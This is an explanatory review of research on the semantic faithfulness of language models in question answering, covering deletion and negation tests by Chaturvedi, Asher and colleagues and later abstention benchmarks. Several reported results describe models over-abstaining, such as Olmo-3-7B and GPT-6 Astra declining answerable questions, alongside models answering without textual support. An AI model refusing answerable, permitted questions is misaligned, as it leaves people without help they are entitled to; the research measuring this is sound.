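# Nicholas Asher and colleagues on the semantic faithfulness of language models in question answering

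## What is semantic faithfulness, and how can it be tested?

A system that answers questions about a text is semantically faithful if it gives an answer when, and only when, the meaning of the text supports that answer. Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) defined this property and tested eight language models for it in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*. In one example, the text is a children's story about Cotton, a white kitten who lives above a barn. When asked "Did she live alone?", the model XLNet correctly answered "no". The researchers then deleted the sentence that supports this answer, "But Cotton wasn't alone in her little home above the barn, oh no", and XLNet still answered "no" when asked again.

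Akshay Chaturvedi is the first author of the study, which the team posted in December 2022 and *Computational Linguistics* published in March 2024. The last author, Nicholas Asher, is an emeritus research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and works at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse. He is a formal semanticist, which means he uses logic to study meaning. His CV lists a Yale doctorate in philosophy on truth conditions and semantic competence.

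### Entailment and the definition

Formal semanticists describe the meaning of a sentence by its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use the sentence "John has at least two cats". If John may have zero, one, two or three cats, this sentence is true in two of the four possible situations. "John has at least one cat" is true in those two and in one more. A text semantically entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible situation in which the whole text is true, so the first sentence about John entails the second.

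Chaturvedi and colleagues write T ⊨ φ when a text T entails a sentence φ. They write T, Q ‖= φ when φ answers the question Q and follows from the content of T. Let M(T) be the language model's representation of the text, so that M(T), Q ‖= φ means that the model gives φ as its answer. Now take two answers, φ and ψ, that are equivalent given the text (T ⊨ φ ↔ ψ), and two questions, Q and Q′, that are also equivalent given the text (T ⊨ Q ↔ Q′). The model is semantically faithful to T if and only if both of these hold:

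(1) T, Q ‖= φ if and only if M(T), Q ‖= ψ

(2) M(T), Q ‖= ψ if and only if M(T), Q′ ‖= ψ

Condition (1) requires the model's answers to match those the text supports, though the wording may differ. Condition (2) requires the model to answer the same way when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

The experiments cover only the case in which φ and ψ are the same answer. Condition (1) then becomes "T, Q ‖= φ if and only if M(T), Q ‖= φ", which means that the model should give an answer exactly when the text supports it. This leaves out equivalent answers, such as "Cotton" and "the white kitten" in reply to a question about who did something in the story.

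Asher and colleagues illustrate the definition with the sentence "a blue car is in front of a red house" and the question "was the car red?" The text supports "no". A model that responds only to the presence of the word "red" may answer "yes", which breaks condition (1) in two ways: it gives an answer the text does not support and fails to give the one the text does support. Such a model has lost the sentence's predicate–argument structure, that is, which object has which property. Condition (2) applies when the question is reworded. Given this text, "was there a red car?" has the same answer as "was the car red?", so a faithful model answers "no" to both.

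Researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, studied models that output an answer with an explanation, and found that the explanation often did not fit the answer. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, describe one case in which they instructed Llama2-7b to reply "entailment" whenever a hypothesis could not be false if the premise was true. The model wrote that the hypothesis could not be false, and then replied "neutral". Semantic faithfulness does not depend on explanations, since a model could answer exactly as the text warrants while giving bad reasons or none.

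### Entailment in a predictor of words

A language model learns which words are likely to follow other words. Asher thinks this is compatible with an account of meaning based on truth conditions, though the two seem far apart. In continuation semantics, which he and others have developed, the meaning of a text consists of the longer texts that can continue it. A story that begins with a white kitten can go on to mention her sisters, but it cannot consistently deny later that she is white. In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) show how to derive entailment from this idea. They let strings of sentences describe possible situations, and a text entails a sentence exactly when every string that satisfies the text also satisfies the sentence. A language model assigns probabilities to continuations, and if it assigned them correctly, it would distinguish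 consistent strings from inconsistent ones and so would have mastered entailment.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen reached a similar conclusion by another route. They proved that entailment can be recovered from an ideal language model's probabilities if the people who wrote its training text balanced informativeness against brevity. The simplest version of the proof assumes that speakers pick at random among the sentences they believe. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a similar test on real models and detected entailment well above chance, but the test worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

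Asher doubts that training can make a model fully faithful. The 2023 paper contains a proof that language models cannot fully learn entailment, because entailment ranges over infinitely many situations. The proof assumes either that a model starts from an uninformative prior and learns by induction, or that the probability it gives to a string keeps falling as the string grows. The proof does not rule out success on texts of limited length, so whether a particular model is faithful to a story of a few hundred words has to be tested by experiment.

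Continuation semantics also affects how the experiment should be run, because a model that tracks likely continuations will react to unlikely ones. If an experimenter inserts a bare "not" into a story and the answer changes, the cause may be the awkward wording rather than the change in meaning. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore wanted people, rather than a mechanical rule, to make the edits so that they would read naturally. For instance, to reverse the answer to "was Cotton white?", they replaced the opening description with "there lived a little kitten named Cotton. Cotton was not white."

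### What an unchanged answer proves

That last edit is a negation intervention, in which the researchers rewrite the text, with or without the word "not", to flip the correct answer to a yes/no question. The edit for the question about living alone is a deletion intervention, which removes the rationale (the passage that human annotators marked as supporting the answer) so that the text no longer supports the answer.

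Chaturvedi and colleagues interpret the results causally, since they want the content of a text to "causally figure" in a model's inferences. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, still describe the tests in much the same terms. The reasoning relies on a counterfactual view of causation, which Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. On the version that Chaturvedi and colleagues use, A causes B only if B would not have happened without A. If the model gives the same answer after the rationale is removed, the answer did not depend on the rationale, and they conclude that the information in the rationale is "not causally involved in the inference".

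This is a stronger conclusion than the test supports. Mueller, who writes about experiments on the internal components of neural networks, gives a standard counterexample. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke the bottle. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not.

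In question answering, a model can often reach the same answer without the text it relied on. For example, the team used a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality. A model may have learned both men's nationalities in training, so it could answer without the passage, though it may still rely on the passage when it is there. Other cues in the text can also lead a model to the same answer. *SConU* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language models, reprints more of the kitten story, and without the key sentence the text still mentions the farmer's horses asleep in the barn. That does not entail that Cotton had company, but it gives a model some reason to guess "no". And on any yes/no question, a model that guesses blindly has a fair chance of repeating its earlier answer.

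Chaturvedi and colleagues concede part of this. After saying that the rationale is not a cause of the answer, they add that "at least" it is not necessary for computing the answer, which is the claim their evidence supports. They also found a few CoQA stories with a second sufficient source for the answer in the text itself. In one, a girl named Sandy says that her father has lost his job, and another character repeats the news later, so "Who was unemployed?" is still answerable after Sandy's line is deleted. The kitten story also has a second source, since Cotton shares her bed with her mother and sisters in the sentence after the rationale. The researchers therefore cut each CoQA story off after the rationale before they deleted anything. This removes later repetitions but does not address stored knowledge or suggestive details earlier in the story.

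The objection does not make the models faithful, however, because the formal definition requires a model to withhold an answer once the text no longer supports it, whatever produced the answer before. A model that keeps its answer after the rationale is deleted is therefore unfaithful, provided that the deletion really removed the support. How much the rationale contributed before the deletion remains unknown. Negation intervention is the more demanding test here because the edited text contradicts the old answer, so the model must follow the passage over any stored fact or stray cue that favors that answer. On CoQA, accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points under negation intervention.

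### The texts, the models and the score

The researchers needed questions with rationales, which they took from two existing datasets. For one of these, *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) collected 127,000 questions in about 8,000 conversations about passages from children's stories, novels, news, Wikipedia and other sources. In each pair of crowd workers, one asked questions and the other highlighted a stretch of the passage, the rationale, then edited it into a natural answer. The rationale shows only what one reader relied on, whereas the deletion test assumes that it is both sufficient and necessary for the answer.

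Some rationales also do not entail their answers. Reddy and colleagues examined 150 questions and found that 27.2% required common sense or similar inference beyond the wording. One question asks whether a character was loud and boisterous, and in the rationale he moves his feet with "the lithe softness of a cat". Readers can infer that the answer is no because they know cats move quietly, but it does not follow from the meaning of the words alone.

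The other dataset, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), contains 113,000 questions that require a reader to combine several Wikipedia documents. One question is how many hypermarkets a chain operated at the end of 2016, with the chain identified only as the buyer of a firm named Euromarché. One paragraph names the buyer, Carrefour, and another gives the number. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave their models only the two relevant paragraphs for each question, because the models could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

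Neither dataset gives a model much reason to abstain by answering "unknown", which is the correct answer to 1.26% of the questions in the CoQA training data and to none in HotpotQA. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on these datasets has therefore seen few or no examples in which the text doesn't contain the answer.

The researchers fine-tuned six of the eight models in this way: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each in a "base" and a "large" version. All date from 2018 and 2019, and their scores are now of historical interest. For most questions, these models select a stretch of the text as the answer, with separate outputs for "yes", "no" and "unknown". BERT and RoBERTa were also trained to mark which words belong to the rationale, so they had practice locating the passage that the deletion test removes. The researchers did not fine-tune the other two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003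 from OpenAI's InstructGPT family. Instead, they put the text and the question into a prompt, without worked examples.

The main score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, so "a Republican candidate" does not match "Republican". A high score is good on intact texts. After a deletion, the researchers still compare the model's answer with the original one, which the text no longer supports, so a high score becomes a sign of unfaithfulness. The six fine-tuned models scored around 50% on CoQA in that condition. A low score is harder to interpret because a model can reach it by abstaining or by giving a different wrong answer, so the researchers also report how often each fine-tuned model replied "unknown".

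## Do models keep their answer when the supporting passage is deleted?

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that models often keep their answer when the supporting passage is deleted. The fine-tuned models scored around 50% on CoQA, and the result on HotpotQA was worse, with the deletion changing the scores very little. The edited texts still contained the answer as a loose word or phrase, and the models had little or no training in abstaining, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models did not depend on what the text meant. Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models with explicit instructions to abstain, and many of those models still answer without support.

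### How the researchers edited the texts

For CoQA, the researchers cut the story off after the sentence that contains the rationale, then delete every sentence that the rationale comes from. If the original answer no longer appears in the remaining text, they add it to the end. Without this last step, models that select their answers from the text would look faithful whenever the answer was deleted with the rationale, simply because they could not select it.

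One example is the story "Alan works in an office. He goes to a nearby park after ..." The question is "Where does Alan go after work?", and the second sentence is the rationale. After the edit, the story reads "Alan works in an office. park." Nothing in it indicates where Alan goes, so the correct reply is "unknown".

Chaturvedi and colleagues had to restore the answer in 5,351 of the 7,271 CoQA test cases and 5,855 of the 7,119 HotpotQA cases. They found no repeated information in the HotpotQA texts, so they did not truncate them.

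A stray word at the end of a story reads oddly, so the researchers also made a second version of the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 writes a natural sentence containing the answer to replace the bare word. In one story, a puppy named Rudy has been friends with a boy named Thomas for almost a year. GPT-3.5 supplied the sentence "I haven't seen my family in almost a year due to the pandemic." XLNet-large still answered "almost a year" when asked how long the two had been friends. GPT-3.5 produced a usable sentence in 4,329 of the CoQA cases and 5,457 of the HotpotQA cases, and the researchers dropped the others.

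### What the older models did

The table gives exact-match scores under original training, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the unaltered data. A high score in the "deleted" columns is a sign of unfaithfulness.

| Model | CoQA, truncated | CoQA, deleted | CoQA, deleted, natural sentence | HotpotQA, intact | HotpotQA, deleted | HotpotQA, deleted, natural sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.1 | 48.2 | 44.3 | 56.7 | 48.5 | 52.2 |
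| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 59.6 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 15.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| XLNet-base | 74.2 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Truncation alone made almost no difference on CoQA, so the drop in the second column comes from deleting the rationale. Exact match fell from 67.1–78.5% on the truncated stories to 44.3–57.8% without the rationale. The models were somewhat sensitive to the missing passage, but far less than a faithful model would be. In five of the six comparisons between a base model and its large version, the large one repeated the unsupported answer more often.

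Exact match also understates the problem because it misses cases where the model gave a different answer that the text should not have supported either. After deletion, BERT-base repeated the original answer in 48.2% of cases, gave a different one in about half, and abstained in only 2.0%. XLNet-large abstained most often, in 31.7% of cases.

On HotpotQA, RoBERTa-large's exact-match score rose from 64.5% to 70.0% after the deletion, while its F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, fell from 80.0% to 75.2%. The model probably found the answer slightly less often but selected exactly the right words more often because the answer now stood alone at the end of the text. When a natural sentence replaced the bare answer, exact match dropped to 18.4%, but the model replied "unknown" to only 3.9% of these questions.

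Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial cues. They suggest that, given a question such as "What color was X?", a model looks for a color word near a mention of X. Some of the errors fit this description well. Asked for Marlene Dietrich's birth year, RoBERTa-large took its answer from the sentence "The year 1901 marked the beginning of a new century."

The two InstructGPT models also kept many of their answers. On CoQA, text-davinci-002 had an exact match score of 46.4% after the deletion and text-davinci-003 had 28.0%. On HotpotQA they scored 14.1% and 25.6%. These scores are harder to interpret because the researchers don't report exact match for the same models on the intact texts. The models also write free-form answers, which makes an exact match less likely. Text-davinci-003's F1 on the edited CoQA stories was 45.6%, well above its exact match score.

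### Other explanations for the unchanged answers

A model can fail this test even if it detects that the supporting passage is missing, because fine-tuning may have taught it to answer every question. "Unknown" is rarely the correct answer in CoQA and never in HotpotQA. Abstention rates after deletion follow the same pattern, reaching 31.7% on CoQA but never exceeding 5.6% on HotpotQA. The fine-tuned models could learn to abstain, since intervention-based training raised their abstention rates above 90%.

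The InstructGPT models had no such fine-tuning, but their prompt may not have told them they could abstain. For CoQA, it also included the two previous questions and answers, but Chaturvedi and colleagues mention no instruction to reply "unknown" if the text lacks the answer. A model that follows instructions could reasonably treat such a prompt as a request for its best guess.

The reinserted answer is also a cue that a human reader might use. In one CoQA story, the narrator opens the door to an elderly lady. One exchange establishes that she is carrying something, and the next question is "What?" After the deletion, the story ends with the words "paper carrier bag" on their own. BERT-base answered "a paper carrier bag," which counts as a failure.

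Most people would probably give that answer too. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume that human readers would change their answers after a deletion, but they report no test of the edited texts on people. They stress that the intervention is "not designed to trick or fool ML models", unlike adversarial tests, which alter a text in ways that should leave a person's answer unchanged. Only answers from human readers could show whether the edited texts work as intended.

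The natural-sentence version addresses part of this objection. The two RoBERTa models repeated the original answer much less often in this version, so the bare word accounts for a large share of their failures. For XLNet and BERT, the scores mostly changed little, and some rose slightly on HotpotQA, so their failures do not depend on an odd fragment at the end of the text. But the new sentence still contains the answer, often as the only phrase of the right type, and it sometimes restores part of the support. For the question of who created the film *Do the Right Thing*, GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence describing Spike Lee as an acclaimed filmmaker. XLNet-base answered "Spike Lee", which is a sensible inference. The new sentences also don't address the models' lack of training in abstaining.

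In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) measured how much a leftover cue affects whether models answer. They gave small language models multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "Not enough information to tell" as an option. In 130 cases, they either deleted every sentence that named the correct disease or replaced its name with a broader category, such as "hyperlipidemia" for "familial hyperlipidemia". Neither version settles the question, but the models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the text named the broader category.

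Stored knowledge can also keep an answer unchanged, particularly on HotpotQA, even if the model used the passage before it was deleted. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) found evidence that a deletion can affect a model even when its answer stays the same. Before a model answers, it assigns a score to every word or word piece in its vocabulary. Lei and Liu compared these scores before and after deleting a supporting sentence. As a control, they also deleted an equally long sentence that did not support the answer.

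They tested four open models on HotpotQA and a similar dataset, and looked at the cases where neither deletion changed the answer. In 82.7% of these, deleting the supporting sentence shifted the pattern of scores more than the other deletion did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An unchanged answer is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored the passage, though the answer is still unfaithful.

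### Newer models with instructions to abstain

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its benchmark, PFaithBench, pairs each of its 3,344 questions with one text that is sufficient to answer it and one that is not. The prompt tells the model to use only the text, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the text is insufficient. The edits that make a text insufficient are small and do not add the answer back. For example, one passage dates the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852, and the edited version mentions only "the beginnings of compulsory education".

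For questions that require several documents, the researchers replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model rewrote the text and two postgraduate students checked the result. The students rejected between a fifth and a quarter of these rewrites, which shows that an edit meant to remove the support for an answer does not always work.

PFaithBench has two main error rates. Over-answering is the percentage of insufficient texts for which the model gives any answer, right or wrong. Over-abstention is the percentage of sufficient texts for which it replies "I don't know". The researchers tested 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They counted a model twice if it can run with and without "thinking", or writing out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows a few of the averages.

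| Model | Over-answering (%) | Over-abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking | 56.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without thinking | 27.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 |

Most of the 39 models over-answer more than they over-abstain, so allowing them to abstain does not solve the problem. The rates vary widely, and a low over-answering rate can reflect a general tendency to abstain. Olmo-3-7B has the lowest over-answering rate, but it also abstains on almost half of the texts that contain the answer. Thinking has no consistent effect. It doubles over-answering in Qwen3.6-27B but cuts it from 32.1% to 17.3% in Qwen3.5-9B.

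Stored knowledge explains only part of the over-answering. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the correct answer when the text was insufficient to answer the question. Averaged over its two settings, Qwen3.6-27B answered 42.2% of these questions, but only 12.7% correctly. The 12.7% misses some recall because about a quarter of the questions have a deliberately false reference answer, so a model that recalled the true fact would be marked wrong. Even so, most of the unsupported answers were probably wrong guesses.

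Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, reached a similar conclusion with an earlier generation of models. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including mathematics and science problems with the necessary context removed. Fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, and models often gave a definite final answer even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt improved abstention but did not make it reliable.

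### Deleting one example from a linguistics puzzle

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) applied deletion to a task that requires more inference. They took 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. They made two altered versions of each puzzle. In one they deleted a random example, and in the other they deleted the example whose unique words were needed for the most questions. They told the models to reply "N/A" to any question they could not solve from the puzzle alone.

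The models rarely abstained. Across the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini 3 Flash on 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30. These counts fall to 0, 2 and 21 if we exclude puzzles on which the same model had also abstained when all the examples were present. Claude's 21 abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they did not depend on how much damage the deletion had done.

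The models also kept giving correct answers. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on an altered version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. This does not necessarily mean it ignored the text. The puzzles and their solutions are public, so the model may have seen them in training. The remaining examples may also contain words with the same stem or ending as a deleted word. And the score for a whole puzzle includes many questions that the deletion did not affect.

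A puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, shows how a solver can recover missing information. Only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and by Majmudar and Filatova's criterion, two questions become unanswerable without that example. But one of those questions asks for a translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god". A solver can guess that *hoti* means "is" and then use that meaning to answer the other question. Gemini scored 88% on this puzzle with and without the example. Its average score across all the puzzles fell from 73.0% to 27.0% when the researchers removed every example, which shows that it did use the examples.

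### The strongest current models

Most tests of more recent models use materials other than stories, and their results are mixed. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) gives four versions of the evidence for each of 40 questions, including one with the evidence removed and one that contradicts it. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 94.4% on a measure of joint success across conditions, while two small open models did far worse. The test is small, but it shows that this kind of unfaithfulness is not inevitable in a language model.

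*EarthRecord* (2026) contains questions about satellite images and accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer. When that was the correct answer, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol abstained in all 36 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35. However, GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions that asked it to recognise something, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions on every attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on the unanswerable questions is therefore partly due to a general tendency to abstain.

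The multiple-choice benchmark in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows the same tendency. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstention rose by 11.1 percentage points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 points for Claude Fable 5.1, the largest increases among eight models. But ChatGPT Astra already abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the correct option was present. The benchmark is a less direct test of semantic faithfulness because it removes an answer option rather than a supporting passage.

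*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) comes closer to the original deletion test. Zhang and Li gave AI agents, which can write and run code, biology questions and data files from which they had removed the evidence for the answer. In one run, they deleted the gene that identifies a certain type of cell from the data, then asked which gene identifies that type. The agent noted that the gene, PECAM1, was missing but still answered "PECAM1" because it was "the only option left".

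Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. After the researchers withdrew the evidence, the agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit, because the original answer still counted as correct. As with the InstructGPT models, the agents answered without evidence partly because the questions gave them no explicit way to abstain. Adding one reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

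## Do models notice when the text is reversed or the question reworded?

The older models often gave the same answer to a yes/no question after Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote the text to reverse its meaning. Some also changed their answers when the researchers reworded a question. A few of the reversed texts have disputable labels, but this probably explains only a small part of the failures. Researchers have found similar mistakes in models from 2025 and 2026, mostly on materials other than stories.

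### How the researchers reversed the texts

Chaturvedi and colleagues drew 275 yes/no questions at random from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA, and edited each rationale by hand to flip the correct answer. Only 72 of the CoQA edits added or removed "no" or "not", and about 25 of these made no other change (for instance, "six corn plants" became "no corn plants"). Most edits replaced one fact with another. In a passage about Leeds, one edit changed the dominant industry from wool to timber, which reversed the answer to whether wool was the strongest industry.

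Nearly all the HotpotQA questions ask whether two people or things have something in common, such as a nationality. Adding "not" is not enough to flip these answers, so the researchers changed facts about the people or things, for example by replacing "American" with "Australian".

The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with the original text, with the reversed text, and with both. The first six models had the original training.

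| Model | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, reversed | HotpotQA, both | CoQA, original | CoQA, reversed | CoQA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.6 | 39.0 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| BERT-large | 71.1 | 39.0 | 10.1 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 61.6 | 45.9 | 9.4 | 81.8 | 61.8 | 47.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.9 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| XLNet-base | 69.8 | 37.1 | 6.9 | 85.1 | 64.7 | 52.0 |
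| XLNet-large | 84.3 | 47.8 | 33.3 | 90.2 | 68.7 | 59.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 79.2 | 49.7 | 31.4 | 88.0 | 61.1 | 53.5 |
| text-davinci-003 | 90.0 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 |

On CoQA, accuracy fell by 19 to 22 percentage points for the fine-tuned models. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that accuracy also fell by about 20% for the InstructGPT models, but their table shows drops of 27 points for text-davinci-002 and 33 points for text-davinci-003.

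The drop in accuracy understates the problem because a model can be right about the reversed text by accident. If it wrongly answers "no" to the original question and repeats "no" after the edit, its answer becomes correct. The "both" columns exclude these cases. BERT-large answered only 10.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with both texts, whereas tossing a coin each time would give 25%. On the other 89.9%, it was right about exactly one version, so it gave the same answer twice if it only ever answered "yes" or "no". On CoQA, RoBERTa-large was right about exactly one version for 32% of the questions, and text-davinci-003 for 42%.

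Models show a similar gap on CondaQA, a 2022 dataset about negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) explains that crowd workers made several edits to each of 1,289 Wikipedia passages, and that a model is "consistent" on a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the passage. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) list an accuracy of 54.1% for RoBERTa-large but a consistency of only 13.6%. For BERT-large, the figures are 46.3% and 2.2%.

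### Is the word "not" the difficulty?

Chaturvedi and colleagues report that models generally handled the 25 or so CoQA edits that only added or removed "no" or "not". They cite RoBERTa-large, which failed to change a previously correct answer in 73 cases, only 6 of them "trivial". If the trivial cases are these simple edits, the evidence is weak, because RoBERTa-large failed on about 24% of the simple edits (6 of about 25) and about 27% of the others (67 of about 250).

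The evidence for the InstructGPT models is stronger. The researchers gave them single sentences such as "The blue car was standing in front of a house that was not red" and asked "Was the house red?" Both models answered every question correctly. They could therefore process a plain "not" in a short text, so their errors on the reversed stories must have another source. Questions about those stories often require a model to infer that a new fact is incompatible with the old answer.

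### Are the new labels correct?

One of the edited CoQA stories is a news report about a killing. In the original, an official says that a door "was apparently kicked in", and the correct answer to "Was the house broken into?" is "yes". In the edited version, the door "was open, leaving the possibility that the killers had been invited in", and the researchers changed the correct answer to "no".

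This label is doubtful. A possible invitation does not rule out a break-in, so the text supports neither "yes" nor "no". A semantically faithful model should answer "unknown", which the researchers' scoring would count as an error. A model that still answers "yes" is unfaithful because the text does not support its answer, but it does not contradict the text. Deletion intervention already tests for unsupported answers.

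The paper's appendix contains six more examples in which a model gave the same answer to both versions. Three have clear labels, including the passage about Leeds. In the second, from a novel, "wifeless" became "married", but BERT-large still answered that the character was not married. In the third, a magazine became a book, but RoBERTa-large still counted it as a magazine.

The other three are arguable:

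- In a children's story, a fish and her friend need a bottle to send a reply to a girl's note. The edited version ends with "they never found a suitable bottle", and the question is "Did they write back?" Most readers would probably say no, but the two could have written a reply that they were unable to send.
- One question asks whether two men are both television writers. The edit describes one of them as "a German television film director and writer", which leaves open whether he writes for television.
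- Another question asks whether two films are both documentaries about war. To a description of a film about the writer James Agee, the researchers added "and his war with the US", which sounds like a figure of speech. XLNet-base answered "yes" to both versions, so its clearer mistake was on the original text.

Six selected examples cannot show how many of the 434 labels are disputable, and here too the researchers report no scores from human readers. People also miss such changes sometimes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models made similar errors when a one-word change to a problem about cause and effect changed the correct answer.

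Even so, disputed labels probably don't explain most of the failures. If half of RoBERTa-large's 73 unchanged answers on CoQA were defensible, it would still have missed a clear reversal in about one story in eight. On HotpotQA, where the researchers could often swap one nationality for another, BERT-large hardly ever switched its answer correctly.

### Which object is red?

Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested whether models track predicate–argument structure. They wrote five sentence templates, each with two objects and two colors, such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house." The other templates pair a ball with a bat, a shirt with a jacket, a window with a door, and a glass with a table. By varying the colors, they made 130 one-sentence stories.

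They asked four questions about each story, 520 in all. For the story about the car, the answer is "yes" to "Was the car blue?" and "Was the house red?", and "no" to "Was the car red?" and "Was the house blue?" A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%.

The three base models scored between 50% and 51%. BERT-base answered "no" to every question, and the other two nearly always gave the same answer. Among the large models, RoBERTa-large scored 99.4%, BERT-large 95.2% and XLNet-large 75.2%.

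When the researchers then changed questions like "Was the car red?" to "Was there a red car?", BERT-large's accuracy fell to 77.3%. The model was still right every time the answer was "yes", but it was wrong 45% of the time when the answer was "no". The researchers then replaced "there" with "the", which produces the ungrammatical "Was the a red car?" Accuracy rose to 98.1%, so the word "there" had caused the errors, not the new word order.

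XLNet-large must have changed its answer to at least 38% of the questions, because its share of "no" answers fell from 74.8% to 36.3%. Its accuracy changed only from 75.2% to 79.8%, which made it seem more stable.

The InstructGPT models did far better. Text-davinci-002 scored 99.6% on the original questions and 93.8% on the reworded ones. In many of its 34 errors, adding a space to the prompt reversed the answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues think this suggests that the model was not using the sentence's structure as it should, even where it answered correctly. But the model may just have given both answers nearly equal probability in these few cases, so that any small change could reverse the result.

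Text-davinci-003 made no errors, and extra spaces did not affect it. However, of the 26 questions of the form "Was there a red car?" where only the other object was red, it answered 14 with "not necessarily" and 12 with "no". Asher and colleagues count this as instability.

It is inconsistent, but "not necessarily" is arguably the more accurate reply. A story about a blue car does not rule out a second car that is red. "Was there a red car?" has the same answer as "Was the car red?" only if the story mentions every car, which readers normally assume but the sentence does not entail. Answering "yes" is still a mistake, since nothing in the story supports a red car.

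### Did larger models do better?

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that larger models did better on the color questions but not on the deletion or negation interventions. For negation, this holds only if models are judged by their drop in accuracy, which was bigger for the large version of a model in all six comparisons. The large versions started from higher scores, and in all six comparisons they answered more questions correctly on both the original and the negated text. On HotpotQA, RoBERTa-base was correct on both texts for 9.4% of questions and RoBERTa-large for 49.1%.

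Larger models therefore did better with reversed texts, though none became reliable. On CoQA, both InstructGPT models did worse than RoBERTa-large, an older model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the dataset.

### Negation in newer models

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell if a statement fits a source text. They used GPT-4o to add one "not" to each statement, reversing the correct judgment, and kept 1,950 pairs that passed automated checks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3% on answers to questions and from 78.3% to 45.0% on replies in dialogues, where guessing would give about 50%. The models tended to reject negated statements whether or not they were correct. All four models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers negated the statement rather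 than the source text.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial models by negating the question. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" has failed to respond to the "not". Among questions the models had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer to 52% of the negated versions and Claude Sonnet 5 to 40%. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

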